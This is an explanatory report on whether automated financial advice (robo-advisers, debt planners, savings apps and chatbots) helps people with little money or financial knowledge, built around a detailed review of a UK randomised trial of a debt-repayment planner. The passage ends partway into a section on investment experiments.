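# Automated financial advice for people with little money or financial knowledge

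## What automated financial advice is, and what feeling competent and in control means

Automated financial advice consists of recommendations about money that software produces from a person's data or questions, with little or no human involvement. It can cover which funds to buy, which debt to pay off first, how much to put aside this week or what a letter from a lender means. The first well-known products invested savings and became known as robo-advisers. The term has since broadened, and *Robo-Advice* (D'Acunto and Rossi, 2023) applies it to spending, saving, investing and borrowing. In the narrower sense, a robo-adviser is a specialised service, usually one that recommends or manages an investment portfolio. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were not built specifically to give financial advice, but many people use them for it.

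The case for automation starts with the shortcomings of human advisers. Advisers have limited hours, so they concentrate on wealthy clients. An article from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, points out that these clients tend to be better equipped to decide for themselves. Paying for advice also doesn't guarantee that it's good. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites research on Canadian households in which the adviser's own taste in investments explained more of a client's portfolio than the client's age or tolerance for risk did. Those portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds that adjust with age. Serving one more customer with software costs little, so a provider could in principle serve somebody with $200 as readily as somebody with $200,000.

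It is harder to tell whether automated advice benefits people with low incomes, few savings or heavy debts, partly because it could help them in two ways. It could leave them with more money, or make them feel more able to manage money and more in control of it. Most studies measure only one of these.

### Four kinds of tool

Automated portfolio managers invest people's savings. Feng and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The customer answers a questionnaire about goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk, an algorithm picks a mix of holdings that balances expected return against risk, and the software then keeps the mix on target. A teacher who puts away $100 a month for retirement might get 80% shares and 20% bonds. If shares rise until they make up 87% of the portfolio, the software sells some and buys bonds without the teacher having to do anything.

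A debt repayment planner recommends how to pay off debts. For example, someone might owe money on two credit cards, one charging 19% a year and the other 29%, and have $150 a month to spare beyond the minimum payments. Once somebody has collected the balances, rates and minimums, the planner needs only easy arithmetic to recommend putting the whole $150 toward the 29% card until that balance is gone.

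Automated savings apps make small, frequent transfers into savings. The software uses pay dates, bills and recent spending to estimate how much the account can spare, then transfers that amount. It might move $12 shortly after payday and nothing in the week when rent is due. A transfer on the wrong day can overdraw the account.

Someone with two loan offers can type the terms into a general-purpose chatbot and ask which is cheaper. Until recently, the chatbot had little information beyond what the user typed. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting American subscribers to its Pro plan link their bank accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks (Quartz, 2026). The access was read-only, so the chatbot could analyse balances and debts but could not move money. By November, Anthropic's Claude also had a finance feature that reads bank accounts, according to *Claude Personal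 Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026). Days later, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) described a new Wallet feature that will go beyond advice by letting ChatGPT's agents make purchases for the user.

Chatbots now seem to reach more people than the specialised services do. Bacudo (2026), in *ChatGPT adds Plaid-linked personal finance preview*, cites an estimate from Plaid that more than 200 million people use ChatGPT for questions about personal finance, though Plaid has a product to sell. Morga (2026), in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, reported a Gallup survey in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year used AI, while robo-advisers were among the least used sources. Only 3% of adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise. Neither usage figure separates poor users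 from rich ones.

### How the tools differ

In *Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto and Rossi (2020) classify robo-advisers by personalisation, involvement, discretion and human contact. They had investment services in mind, but the scheme also applies to the other tools.

Personalisation is the extent to which the advice depends on who the customer is. A target-date fund, which shifts from shares to bonds as retirement approaches, uses only the customer's age. Commercial robo-advisers such as Wealthfront and Betterment ask customers about their income, job security, willingness to take risks and how long they plan to invest, then sort them into categories and give everyone in a category the same plan. Closely tailored advice can go badly wrong for some people. Standard plans are more robust, but they ignore whatever is unusual about a person. This omission may matter more for people in financial need,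 since an overdue electricity bill can be more important than everything on the questionnaire.

Involvement is how often the investor has to act. Some services ask the investor to approve each trade, which keeps the investor in control but takes more attention. Others trade on their own once the investor has approved an initial plan. D'Acunto and Rossi prefer to call these "robo-managers".

Discretion is the power to change or reject what the software recommends. It's easy to confuse with involvement. A service could ask the customer to approve every trade but offer no alternatives, which requires a lot of involvement but gives little discretion. Another could run unattended for years but let the customer change the level of risk at any time. D'Acunto and Rossi place discretion on a scale that runs from leaving people to their own choices to libertarian paternalism, which sets a sensible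 default but lets people opt out.

Some automated services offer no human contact, while in hybrid services an algorithm handles most tasks and a person steps in at sign-up or when markets fall. Hybrids cost more to run and, as D'Acunto and Rossi observe, cater to older and wealthier customers. The people who would most like to talk to someone may therefore get a fully automated service.

A chatbot is at one end of most of these scales. It can respond to anything the user types. The user makes every decision and, unless they link accounts or authorise an agent, also does all the work. A savings app is near the other end. The user consents once at the start, and the app then keeps making transfers until the user stops them. Two tools could give the same person identical advice and get different results because of these differences alone.

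### Low income, low literacy and vulnerability

Writers on financial inclusion often treat financial literacy and vulnerability as the same thing. Financial literacy means knowledge of basics such as interest, inflation and diversification, and researchers usually measure it with a short quiz. Vulnerability is a wider term, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority applies to people whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm takes too little care. It therefore depends partly on how firms behave.

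Having little money, knowing little about finance and being vulnerable to harm are different things. A doctoral student in economics on a small stipend would pass a financial literacy quiz, while a well-paid surgeon may have no idea how compound interest works. A retired bank manager with a good pension, whose wife died last month, could still easily be harmed by a careless firm.

Some evidence suggests that income and financial literacy don't always go together among real people. For *Motivations for personal financial management*, Di Domenico, Ryan and colleagues (2022) gave two samples of American adults a six-question quiz. When they analysed income together with age, gender, household wealth and education, education reliably predicted the score but income did not. Low earners may still score lower on average, since better-educated people tend to earn more, and such a short quiz is noisy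 and could miss a modest link. Even so, a low income alone is a weak guide to how much someone understands.

A tool may help people who lack financial knowledge by giving them an explanation or a good default. This may not help people who lack money, since they may already know which bill to pay first but be unable to pay it.

### Competence, autonomy and control

"Feeling competent and in control" also covers several ideas. In self-determination theory, a long-established account of human motivation, competence is a person's sense of being effective at what they do. People act autonomously when they do something willingly and agree with it, even if they don't do it independently. For example, someone who hands over their savings to a robo-adviser is acting autonomously if they understand why it buys index funds and agree with the reasoning. Someone who makes every payment by hand because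 they are afraid of a debt collector lacks autonomy, even though they are acting independently.

In this theory, a person has autonomous motivation if they keep a budget because they enjoy it or because it serves goals they care about. They have controlled motivation if they keep it out of guilt or because a spouse would be angry if they stopped. A person who has given up on budgeting because it seems pointless or beyond them is in a state called amotivation.

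Two older concepts overlap with these. Self-efficacy, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is the belief that one can perform an action and achieve the result one wants. It affects whether people start, how hard they try and how long they persist after a setback. Financial self-efficacy is the same belief about one's own money. Locus of control, which Julian Rotter introduced in 1954, describes whether people attribute what happens to them to their own actions (an internal locus) or to chance or other people (an external locus). A man may be sure that he can draw up a budget and stick to it, and still think that his finances depend mostly on his landlord and his employer. But the two beliefs usually occur together, and survey questions don't separate them cleanly.

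To study how motives relate to people's finances, Di Domenico and colleagues asked 516 Americans aged 30 to 50, and then another 534 aged 18 to 55, to rate 45 possible reasons for watching a budget, paying bills on time and learning about financial products. In the first survey, autonomous motivation correlated at 0.31 with financial self-efficacy and at 0.40 with financial well-being, a composite of security, satisfaction and being able to afford food and bills. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Amotivation was associated with lower self-efficacy and with spending more than one earns. People who acted under pressure saved more, but after adjusting for income, other background factors and the other motives, the researchers no longer found that link, and pressure was associated with lower well-being. In the second survey, autonomous motivation correlated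 with all four measures of financial health, most strongly with planning, at 0.37.

People who managed their money willingly felt more capable, but they knew barely more about finance. The correlation between knowledge and autonomous motivation was 0.12 in the first survey and 0.07 in the second, and the second was too small to distinguish from zero.

The surveys recorded what people reported about themselves at one point in time. Willing budgeters may end up better off, but people whose finances are going well may also come to enjoy budgeting. The surveys also didn't test any automated tool, so they can't show that software can make people who feel pressured to budget willing to do it. They do give a reason to ask how a tool makes people feel about complying with it, as well as whether they comply.

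### The low self-efficacy trap

The stakes are higher for people in serious debt. *The low self-efficacy trap* (Kempson and Poppe, 2024) analysed interviews with 28 people in Norway who had, or had once had, unmanageable payment problems alongside ill health. Some interviews lasted three hours and followed a timeline from the first missed payments onwards.

The trap tends to begin when a person who owes money to several creditors has to work out the totals, contact each creditor and propose a plan. When some creditors refuse, the person becomes less confident that they can negotiate, so they stop trying and often stop answering letters and calls. A creditor then obtains a deduction from their income, which leaves less for the other creditors. Arrears grow, and the next attempt looks more hopeless than the last. Laura, a lone mother with chronic ill health, described putting bills aside to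 pay in a week or so and then forgetting them.

Six of the 28 had persistently low incomes and poor health. They had lived with payment problems for just over 14 years on average, and none had found a lasting solution. Another eleven had mental health conditions that had disrupted how they managed money. Their payment problems had lasted 16 years on average, and one had found a solution. The remaining eleven had once earned more, had borrowed too much and had started with high self-efficacy. Nine of them had solved their problems or were on track to, after an average of 5.5 years.

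The study's 28 long interviews can show a mechanism, but they can't establish that self-efficacy explains the difference between the groups. People were sorted into those groups using both self-efficacy and financial ability to repay, and the former higher earners more often had relatives who could pay off a debt. Kempson and Poppe also recruited partly through a self-help group and a lobby organisation for debtors, and they interviewed no creditors.

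Norway's state money advisers try to empower clients by having them do things for themselves. Many of the people interviewed for *The low self-efficacy trap* got a spreadsheet with instructions to list their income, assets and creditors and attach documents. Most couldn't manage it, and experienced it as one more failure. One interviewee, Paula, repeatedly asked for help and was told each time that she had "to get control", which was what she wanted help with. An automated debt planner that produces a correct list of calls but leaves the user to make them could easily have the same effect. Kempson and Poppe also argue that attempts to raise people's self-efficacy will probably fail while creditors and agencies keep undermining it.

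### Feeling able, being able and doing well

Peter, in his late thirties, was one of the interviewees who started out confident that they could manage. For 12 years he refinanced his debts and ran his credit cards to the limit while hiding the problem from his wife, until a lender obtained an order to take possession of his home. His self-efficacy was high for most of that time, and it may have kept him from looking for help sooner.

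Milder versions are common. In a nationally representative American survey from 2018, which Di Domenico and colleagues cite, 71% of adults believed they had a high level of financial knowledge. Based on the survey's quiz, 34% did, and only 7% answered every question correctly. In Di Domenico and colleagues' first sample, 85% agreed they were good at day-to-day financial matters, but the average quiz score was 2.57 out of 6. Part of that gap comes from the questions, since people can manage a current account well without knowing what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise.

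A good result doesn't require skill, either. The teacher with the portfolio manager may never learn what rebalancing is, and in a randomised trial the users of one debt tool did not learn from it. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether users will still have the tool for their next decision. Skill doesn't guarantee a good result when income doesn't cover the rent, and it doesn't guarantee confidence. Several of the poorest Norwegians had come to see debtors as the reckless spenders shown on a reality show, though low pay and illness had caused their own debts.

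So when someone becomes more confident after using a tool, they may have gained ability, they may be relieved that something else is handling the problem, or they may be making the same kind of mistake as Peter. Telling these apart requires testing the person's knowledge and looking at their accounts, and few studies do both.

### From take-up to net gain

A tool can improve somebody's finances only if they use it, its advice is good for them, they follow that advice, and the gain exceeds the cost.

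The gains from automated advice can shrink quickly, as an invented example shows. A charity offers a debt planner to 1,000 people, and 300 use it. The advice suits 240 of them (80%), and half of those 240 follow it. So 120 people benefit, or 12% of those offered the planner. If each saves $90 a year in interest, the total saving is $10,800. If all 300 users pay a fee of $3 a month, the fees also total $10,800 a year. The 120 still come out ahead, but the other 180 lose money, and the users as a group gain nothing.

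Take-up depends on what providers offer as well as on what people want. Brookings, in an article whose references run to 2022, argued that existing robo-advisers did not serve low-income households, which had no savings to manage and needed help with debt instead. Chatbots have since removed some of that barrier. *Financial literacy, robo-advising, and the demand for human financial advice* (Aristei and Gallo, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of about 5,000 Italian adults. For each additional correct answer on a seven-question quiz, people were 3.4 percentage points less likely to use robo-advice, while those who rated their own financial skills highly were more likely to use it. People who had trouble covering their expenses were also more likely to use it, perhaps partly because software spares them the embarrassment of explaining themselves to an adviser. This seems at odds with the Norwegian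 interviews, where people in the deepest trouble withdrew, but struggling to cover expenses may be a different condition from having given up.

Advice can solve the problem it addresses and still be bad for the person. Brookings points out that most tools solve one problem at a time. Suppose an app builds up $500 in a savings account that pays 4%, while its user carries $500 on a credit card at 24%. The user loses $100 a year by saving the money instead of paying off the card. Questionnaires are another weakness, because people with little financial knowledge may not describe their needs accurately. D'Acunto and Rossi treat it as an open question how well software can manage without a human to interpret the answers. Providers also have their own interests, and Feng and colleagues note that portfolios often favour funds from the institution that runs the service.

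Involvement and discretion matter again when people have to follow the advice. Brookings concludes from the early research that tools requiring continuous effort lose their effect as users stop paying attention, especially users with little financial literacy. In the designs that worked best, people agreed to a plan and the tool then carried it out automatically. Self-determination theory suggests that people can keep their autonomy if they really agreed to the plan, which requires understanding it and not just tapping to accept it.

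Fixed fees take a larger share of small balances. A fee of $3 a month takes 9% a year from $400 but only 0.09% from $40,000. Any calculation of the burden on users should also include overdraft charges after badly timed transfers and the time people spend gathering account details for plans they then abandon.

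## A randomized trial of automated advice on repaying debts

Advice on which debt to pay first is one of the few kinds of automated financial advice that can be proved correct, at least on paper. This makes it a good test of whether people will use a sound recommendation and what they gain from it. *Robo-Advice for Borrower Repayment Decisions* (Chak, Croxson and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of a simple debt repayment planner with 3,423 UK adults. The Financial Conduct Authority ran the trial online in summer 2020.

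### Why repaying debts has a right answer

If two people each have £10,000 to invest, and one would panic and sell if shares fell by a fifth while the other would hardly notice, they probably ought to hold different portfolios. An automated portfolio manager therefore has to estimate the customer's tolerance for risk. It also has to estimate future returns, which no questionnaire can settle and nobody can check in advance.

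Debts are simpler because the contract fixes the rates and fees. Someone who has a set sum for repayments this month and wants to pay lenders as little as possible should make any minimum payment that avoids a late fee, then put the rest toward the debts with the highest rates first. This doesn't depend on forecasts or the borrower's appetite for risk.

The regulator's summary, *Can robo-advice improve borrower repayment decisions?* (Chak, Croxson and colleagues, 2022), gives a sample problem. A person has £500 to split between a credit card with £260 owing at 39.9%, a store card with £146.84 owing at 0% and a second credit card with £472.26 owing at 24.45%. The store card charges a £25 fee if the £20 minimum payment is missed. The best plan is to pay that £20, clear the first credit card and put the remaining £220 toward the second. Someone who skipped the store card payment because the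 debt was at 0% would save 37p in interest over the month but incur the £25 fee.

A known answer also makes the software easier to supervise. A regulator can recalculate the best split and compare it with a planner's recommendation, which would be useful if lenders offered their own planners.

### How the trial worked

Chak and colleagues wrote nine repayment problems with two to four debts each, at interest rates from 0% to 292%, and made three versions of every problem. The easy version gave only balances and rates. The medium version added minimum payments and late fees. The hard version also included promotional wording like that in credit offers, which was irrelevant to the calculation. Each participant solved nine problems in three phases, with one problem of each difficulty per phase.

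The survey software assigned people at random to five groups, which differed only in the second phase. In that phase, a control group worked without help. Two groups could use an automated assistant for free, and one of these also got a short explanation of the assistant's reasoning. The other two groups had to bid for the assistant, one with the explanation and one without. Everyone worked without help in the first and third phases.

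People in the four assisted groups saw each problem, and the most that the tool could save them, before choosing whether to use it. If they used it, the tool filled in the best split, which they could accept or change. The researchers had told them that this split was optimal. Participants got no feedback after each problem on how well they had done. On top of a participation fee, the researchers paid them 10p for every £8 of hypothetical savings, up to £2.

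### Savings forgone

In the easy version of one problem, labelled E, a person has £1,000 to split between three loans: £1,040.55 at 22.5%, £466.74 at 45.9% and £879.04 at 49.5%. British annual percentage rates (APRs) include compounding, so the monthly rate is (1 + APR)^(1/12) − 1, or about 1.71%, 3.20% and 3.41% for these loans.

The best split puts £879.04 toward the 49.5% loan, which clears it, and the remaining £120.96 toward the 45.9% loan. The month's interest is then £11.06 on the £345.78 left on the 45.9% loan and £17.75 on the untouched 22.5% loan, for a total of £28.81. The worst choice is to put the full £1,000 toward the 22.5% loan, which results in £45.57 of interest.

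To compare problems of different sizes, Chak and colleagues placed each choice on a scale between these two extremes:

savings forgone = (interest and fees paid − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

An even three-way split leaves £34.93 of interest, which is £6.12 more than the best result. The person therefore forgoes about 36% of the £16.76 in possible savings. The same formula works for other common ways of dividing the money.

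| How the person divides £1,000 | Interest over the month | Savings forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate first | £28.81 | 0% |
| Smallest balance first | £29.53 | 4% |
| Equal thirds | £34.93 | 36% |
| In proportion to the balances | £36.38 | 45% |
| Everything to the lowest rate | £45.57 | 100% |

Paying off the smallest balance first costs only about 70p here, because the two smaller loans have similar interest rates. Splitting the money equally among the three loans costs much more, because a third of it goes to the loan with the lowest rate.

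The percentages can mislead on their own. In the easy version of problem A, people forwent 26% of the savings on average, which was worth 6p. In the harder versions of problem C, they forwent 42%, worth £21. Late fees also make the worst choice worse, so the same loss becomes a smaller percentage. People lost £2.50 on the easy version of problem E and £3.62 on the harder versions, but the savings they forwent fell from 14.9% to 5.6%.

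### What changed when people had the tool

Before anyone received advice, participants failed to choose the best split in 68.5% of problems. On average, they missed out on 21.9% of the available savings, or £5.93 per problem. In about one in five problems, they did worse than they typically would have by splitting the money at random. Chak and colleagues calculate that mistakes of this size are equivalent to paying an extra 3.55 percentage points of interest a year, or about $222 a year for an American family with $6,270 of credit card debt.

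Free advice removed most of the loss. Savings forgone were 19.6 percentage points lower for people who used the tool than for people who chose unaided. Users might already have differed from non-users, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the random offer of the tool, and got 18 to 19 points. Among everyone offered the free tool, including those who turned it down, savings forgone were 14.6 points lower.

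The tool always recommended the best split, so users could lose savings only by overriding it, which they did just 5.7% of the time. The 19.6 figure therefore mostly reflects how badly people did without the tool. How often people would accept the tool and how often they would override it were much harder to predict than this gain, and both results were encouraging. Participants accepted the free tool in 75.3% of problems. Three quarters of 19.6 is 14.7, so refusals account for nearly all of the gap between the two estimates.

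Low scorers on the financial literacy quiz gained most from the advice. About 46% of participants got three or fewer of the five questions right, and their unaided choices were much worse than those of the 17% who got all five. Since everyone received the same perfect answer, people who had been making costlier mistakes had more to gain, which is probably enough to explain the difference. Chak and colleagues add that people with high literacy overrode the advice more often, but their regression for the first assisted problem showed no clear relationship between literacy and overriding.

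These subgroup results need some caution because, as the researchers acknowledge, they had not specified in advance which characteristics they would examine. Three of the eight they examined showed a steady and statistically significant pattern: financial literacy, self-rated numeracy and aversion to risk. One or two patterns among eight might turn up by chance. The literacy result is more believable than the others because it was the largest and because literacy also predicted how well people chose without advice.

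Explanations made the tool less popular. People accepted it in 80.5% of problems when it came without an explanation and in 69.9% when it came with one. The gap widened with experience, and by the third assisted problem the figures were 79% and 60%. Users had to go through the explanation before they saw the recommended split, and many seem to have been unwilling to do so again. As a result, the benefit of offering the tool was about 2.5 points smaller when it came with explanations. People may care more about reasons when the right answer is open to dispute, as it is in investing, where other experiments have tested explanations.

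### What people would pay

Two of the groups had to say how much they would pay for the tool. The software then drew a random price. Anyone who had bid more than that price bought the tool at that price, and everyone else went without. These rules make it best to bid honestly, since a higher bid risks paying more than the tool is worth to the bidder and a lower bid risks missing a price the bidder would have accepted.

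People bid an average of £6.61 per problem for the tool, which was worth £5.17 in saved interest and fees, according to 2022 conference slides by Chak and colleagues. Among people who sought the tool on the first assisted problem, those with the lowest literacy scores bid 34% of the maximum possible saving, after missing out on 28% of the possible saving in the first phase. Those with the highest scores bid 17%, after missing out on 14%. The group that needed more help therefore offered more for it, but individuals' bids were only loosely related to their past mistakes (the correlation was 0.18).

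Perhaps people underestimated their ability to solve these problems, which is plausible when they get no feedback. They may also have been willing to pay to avoid the work and worry. The most common reason people chose for liking the tool was that it was quick and easy (71%), while 30% liked not having to understand the problem.

Relief from worry is a real benefit, and it may be a large one for somebody with four debts. But a company could use it to charge people more than the advice saves them, and the people with the least financial knowledge bid the most. The trial can't show how much anyone would really pay, because at 10p for every £8, a bid of £6.61 put only about 8p of real money at stake.

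### Wanting to decide for oneself

Of the people who turned down the tool, whether it was free or paid, 54% said they wanted to make their own decisions. Another 21% said they could do better than the algorithm, which was impossible. This belief was nearly as common among people with low literacy scores who turned down the tool (26%) as among those with high scores (31%).

The 54% are harder to call mistaken, because they may have enjoyed the problems, wanted practice or disliked being told what to do. But some people evidently saw asking for a recommendation as giving up control, even though they could have looked at the recommended split and then changed it. In the terms of self-determination theory, they may have equated autonomy with independence.

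After adjusting for literacy, education and other characteristics, Chak and colleagues found that the people who felt most confident about managing money did no better on unaided problems than the least confident, but were 12 percentage points less likely to want the paid tool. Confidence may similarly have kept Peter, the Norwegian borrower, from seeking help.

When people were asked whom they would turn to if they were struggling to repay several debts, 47% chose a human adviser, 33% chose both a human and an automated service, and 20% chose the automated service alone. High take-up of a free tool in an online exercise is therefore weak evidence that people in serious debt would want only software.

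None of this measures whether the tool made people feel more capable or more in control. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry, *Can robo-advice help with debt repayment?* (2020), named hypothetical interest and fees saved as the primary outcome and time spent on each task as the secondary one. The omission is frustrating because the researchers collected most of the data they needed. After the last problem, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 10 how confident they felt managing their money, which is close to a measure of financial self-efficacy. They used the answers to sort people into subgroups and adjust their estimates, but did not report whether people offered the tool ended up more or less confident than the control group. Random assignment would have made that comparison informative.

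### Learning by doing and relying on a tool

After seeing a good tool put money toward the debt with the highest interest rate three times, a user might learn the rule and apply it alone. The tool could also hinder learning, because people who accept a ready-made answer get less practice. Everybody solved the last three problems without help, so the researchers could look for both effects.

All the groups improved a little between the first and last phases. Savings forgone fell by 2.6 percentage points in the control group, 1.0 in the groups offered the tool alone and 2.1 in the groups offered the tool with explanations. The working paper version of the study, *Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice* (Chak, Croxson and colleagues, 2022), concludes that using the tool "crowds out learning-by-doing".

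That wording is stronger than the evidence. Chak and colleagues tested whether each group improved on its own earlier performance. The improvement was statistically significant for the control group (p = 0.002) and the group given the tool with explanations (p = 0.002), but not for the group given the tool alone (p = 0.101). They did not report a test of whether the groups differed from each other, and a significant improvement in only one of two groups doesn't establish that they did. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.8 points for the control group and 0.6 for the tool alone, so in a rough test the 1.6-point gap between them has a standard error of about 1.0 and a p-value of roughly 0.12. The gap between the control group and the group given explanations is only 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

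The trial may also understate any harm the tool does to learning by replacing practice. The comparison pools the free and paid groups, who received the tool in only about half of the problems where they could ask for it, either because they didn't want it or because their bid was too low. In the other problems they practised unaided, like the control group. If the tool does get in the way of learning, its effect on people who always use it could be about twice the pooled difference.

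The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that people didn't noticeably learn from the tool, even when it came with explanations. In Boston College's magazine *Carroll Capital* (2025), Jonathan Reuter, one of the researchers, described the mistakes that former users went on to make. They paid the same amount towards each card, or paid off a small balance at a low rate because it felt good to get rid of a debt. They had seen the tool solve at most three problems in a session of about 25 minutes, so people might learn more from longer use. Users of one investment service, for instance, did change how they later traded on their own.

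Practice didn't help much either. After six unaided problems, the control group still missed out on 18.7% of the savings in the last phase, down from 21.3%. That is a reduction of 2.6 points, compared with 19.6 points for the tool while it was available. Relying on the tool is financially the better choice as long as it stays available and affordable and keeps giving honest advice. But the trial provides little evidence that using the tool improves people's own decisions, and a user who lost access would choose roughly as well as they did before using it.

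### From an online exercise to a household

The participants were repaying imaginary debts with imaginary money. The Money and Pensions Service, in *Does robo-advice improve people's loan repayment decisions?*, warns that nobody knows how well the results would apply to real life, where people may worry more about whether a tool is reliable. The trial also gave participants every balance, interest rate and minimum payment, information that many of the Norwegian debtors described earlier never finished collecting.

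Participants also always had money to allocate, which many real borrowers don't. In an experiment with one lender's customers, Guttman-Kenney found that cardholders often lack ready cash and aim to pay at least the minimum. The best order for extra payments makes no practical difference to someone who has no money to make them.

Even a tool that changes real choices may not reduce debt. *Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment on real credit cards in which a nudge changed how cardholders chose to make payments but did not significantly reduce what they owed. A nudge differs from a debt planner, but the result is a reason to be wary of any trial that measures only people's choices.

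Chak and colleagues broke down their results by financial literacy but not by income, and the low scorers must have included many people who were comfortably off. The researchers also asked whether people had fallen behind on any account, which is the best marker of financial need in the survey, but reported no results for it. About 80% of participants had used some form of credit in the past year, but 63% had used no more than one source, so most had probably not needed to split payments between several debts. Despite quotas meant to make the sample representative, about 58% of participants had a degree, well above the national share.

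In the trial, people with low financial literacy made costlier mistakes and gained more from good advice. The results don't show that people with low incomes gained more, or that they gained anything.

Nobody seems to have repeated the trial. In June 2026 the economics index EconPapers still listed the study as a working paper, nearly four years after its release.

### When the rent is overdue

Minimising interest is a sensible aim for someone who can cover the essentials and has money left over, but it can be dangerous for someone behind on rent or energy bills.

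British debt advisers classify debts by what happens to people who don't pay them. MoneyHelper, a government-backed guidance service, defines priority debts as those with the most serious consequences for non-payment, which aren't necessarily the largest or those with the most interest. They include rent, mortgage payments, council tax, gas and electricity, court fines and child maintenance. Shelter Cymru's *Priority and non-priority debts* tells people to deal with these first. Credit cards come later because their lenders have weaker powers. Newham Council's *Stage 3* explains that a non-priority creditor needs a county court judgment before it can take further legal action.

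Suppose a tenant has £300 to spare. She owes £300 in rent arrears, on which her landlord charges no interest, and £1,000 on a credit card at 39.9%. A planner that minimises interest would put all £300 toward the card, which would save her about £8.50 over the month but leave her exposed to eviction. Such a planner will always rank interest-free rent arrears last because it ignores what creditors can do if they aren't paid.

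A programmer could fix this by treating eviction as a very large late fee, but the software would then need to estimate how likely the landlord is to act, how soon, and whether an offer of £50 a month would prevent eviction. The ranking of priority debts also has exceptions. *Understanding priority debts and bills*, published by The Gazette, puts rent and mortgage payments first for most people and council tax next, but adds that circumstances differ and that some fines grow quickly if people don't pay them at once. Debt repayment is no longer so suitable for automation once the advice depends on judgements like these.

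Chak and colleagues point out that most debt advice serves people who are already in serious difficulty. They wanted to help borrowers earlier, while small improvements could still keep them out of trouble. That is a reasonable aim, but it means they did not intend the advice for the people who need help most.

Simple software can still help people in arrears if its designers start with the consequences of missing each payment. MoneyHelper's *Bill Prioritiser Tool* asks people which bills they are worried about, then shows them which to tackle first and how to deal with each one. A debt planner could start with the same check and compare interest rates only once the essentials were safe.

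### What became of debt-planning apps

Debt planners should be common if the arithmetic is easy and people would pay for them, but Chak and colleagues thought there were surprisingly few, and offered two reasons. Lenders want borrowers to avoid default, but they also earn interest and fees from people who stay in debt, so they have little incentive to help customers repay as cheaply as possible. And in Britain, apps could not easily collect loan balances from different lenders, because data-sharing rules covered payment accounts but not loans.

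The best-known attempt was Tally, an American company founded in 2015. Users linked their credit cards, and Tally tracked the rates and due dates and paid the cards for them. PYMNTS, a payments news site, quotes its pitch as "We pay all your cards, and you pay us back". Tally in effect funded its advice through loans. It advertised credit lines with lower interest rates than the cards, and Fortune (2019) reported that its business model involved lending.

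Tally closed in August 2024 after failing to find more funding. It had once been worth $855 million, according to Banking Dive, and said it had helped customers pay down more than $2 billion of debt. That total doesn't show how much their overall debt fell, because customers who paid off a card with Tally's credit line then owed the money to Tally. A few months before closing, the company had stopped lending directly to consumers and begun offering its software through other businesses. Its failure reflects its funding more than whether its advice worked, but users lost a tool that some had come to rely on, which is a serious drawback given how little people learned in the British trial.

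Newer products also tend to combine planning with lending. In July 2026 the British bank Monzo introduced a loan that automatically finds and settles a customer's other debts (Duncan, 2026, *Monzo partners with ClearScore to offer automated debt consolidation*). IT Brief UK gives its representative rates as 10.2% for loans above £10,000 and 21.8% for smaller ones, along with a warning that consolidating may mean taking longer to repay.

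Moving debt to a cheaper loan can save more than splitting repayments better. After the best possible split in problem E, the borrower still owes £1,386 and pays £28.81 in interest over the month. Moving all of that debt to a loan at 21.8% would cut the interest to about £23. That saving is more than twice the £2.50 that the average mistake on the same problem cost. But a borrower has to qualify for the loan, and people with missed payments often don't, or face a higher rate. Stretching the repayments over more years could also wipe out the saving.

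Updraft, a London app, combines loans, credit reports and financial planning, according to Finextra. A complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service shows how an automated error can affect a user's sense of control. In July 2025 Updraft emailed a customer that his account was in arrears, because system changes had wrongly marked some closed accounts as overdue. He checked his records, couldn't get through by phone or online chat, and left work early because of the stress. The company sent a correction the same day, but he waited until 5 August for a direct reply about his account.

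Few of these services are aimed at people who can't cover their bills. Spiller (2025), in *I saw my friends crushed by debt, so I created SuperFi*, says that most money apps are built for people who want to invest, save or optimise their spending, though he has an interest in saying this because he co-founded a competing app. Free debt advice still fills much of the gap. The Money Advice Trust reports in *Our services help more than 216,000 people tackle £2.9bn of debt* (2026) that its two debt lines helped 216,800 people in 2025 by phone, webchat and digital tools. These people owed an average of more than £13,000 each.

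General-purpose chatbots now do the basic calculation for free. When a Bankrate journalist asked ChatGPT for a plan to pay off several credit cards, it recommended starting with the card with the highest interest rate, as the tool in the British trial would have.

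## Experiments on who makes the final choice and what is explained

In the British debt trial, everyone who accepted help got the same tool and could overrule it. Other experiments have compared different designs of a tool with the same purpose, to test whether it matters who makes the final choice and how much the software explains. Almost all of them are about investing, so they are more relevant to people who lack financial knowledge than to people who lack money.

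### Advice to follow or ignore, and advice that takes effect by default

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, compared three ways of managing £50 over ten weeks. They recruited 1,000 British adults online and randomly assigned them to groups. The participants' average age was about 40, and their incomes were close to the national median. One group got a recommended portfolio every week but had to enter it themselves. In another, the recommendation took effect automatically unless the person changed it. The control group invested alone and didn't know about the software. Around 80% of each group signed up for the ten weeks, so the promise of help did not attract more people. In total, 742 people went on to invest.

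Each participant first chose one of five gambles, ranging from a fixed sum to a coin toss between a large prize and almost nothing. The software based its recommended level of risk on this choice.

In the artificial market, a cash-like asset lost 10% every week. Asset B returned 2.8 times the stake in one of three equally likely outcomes and lost 90% in the other two. Asset C, available from week 4, did the same but paid off in a different outcome, so a cautious investor should hold B and C in equal amounts. Asset D, available from week 7, gained 20% in two outcomes and lost 64% in the third. A mix of 40% cash, 30% B and 30% C always beats D, because it gains 23% in the same two outcomes and loses 58% in the third. D still looks tempting. In an email to the researchers, one participant called it "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and said they would overrule the software until it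 agreed.

Lambrecht and his co-authors used certainty equivalents to measure the monetary loss from poor choices. A portfolio's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that a person would value as highly as the risky portfolio. The loss is the certainty equivalent of the best plan minus that of the person's actual choices.

| | Alone | Advice only | Automatic, with override |
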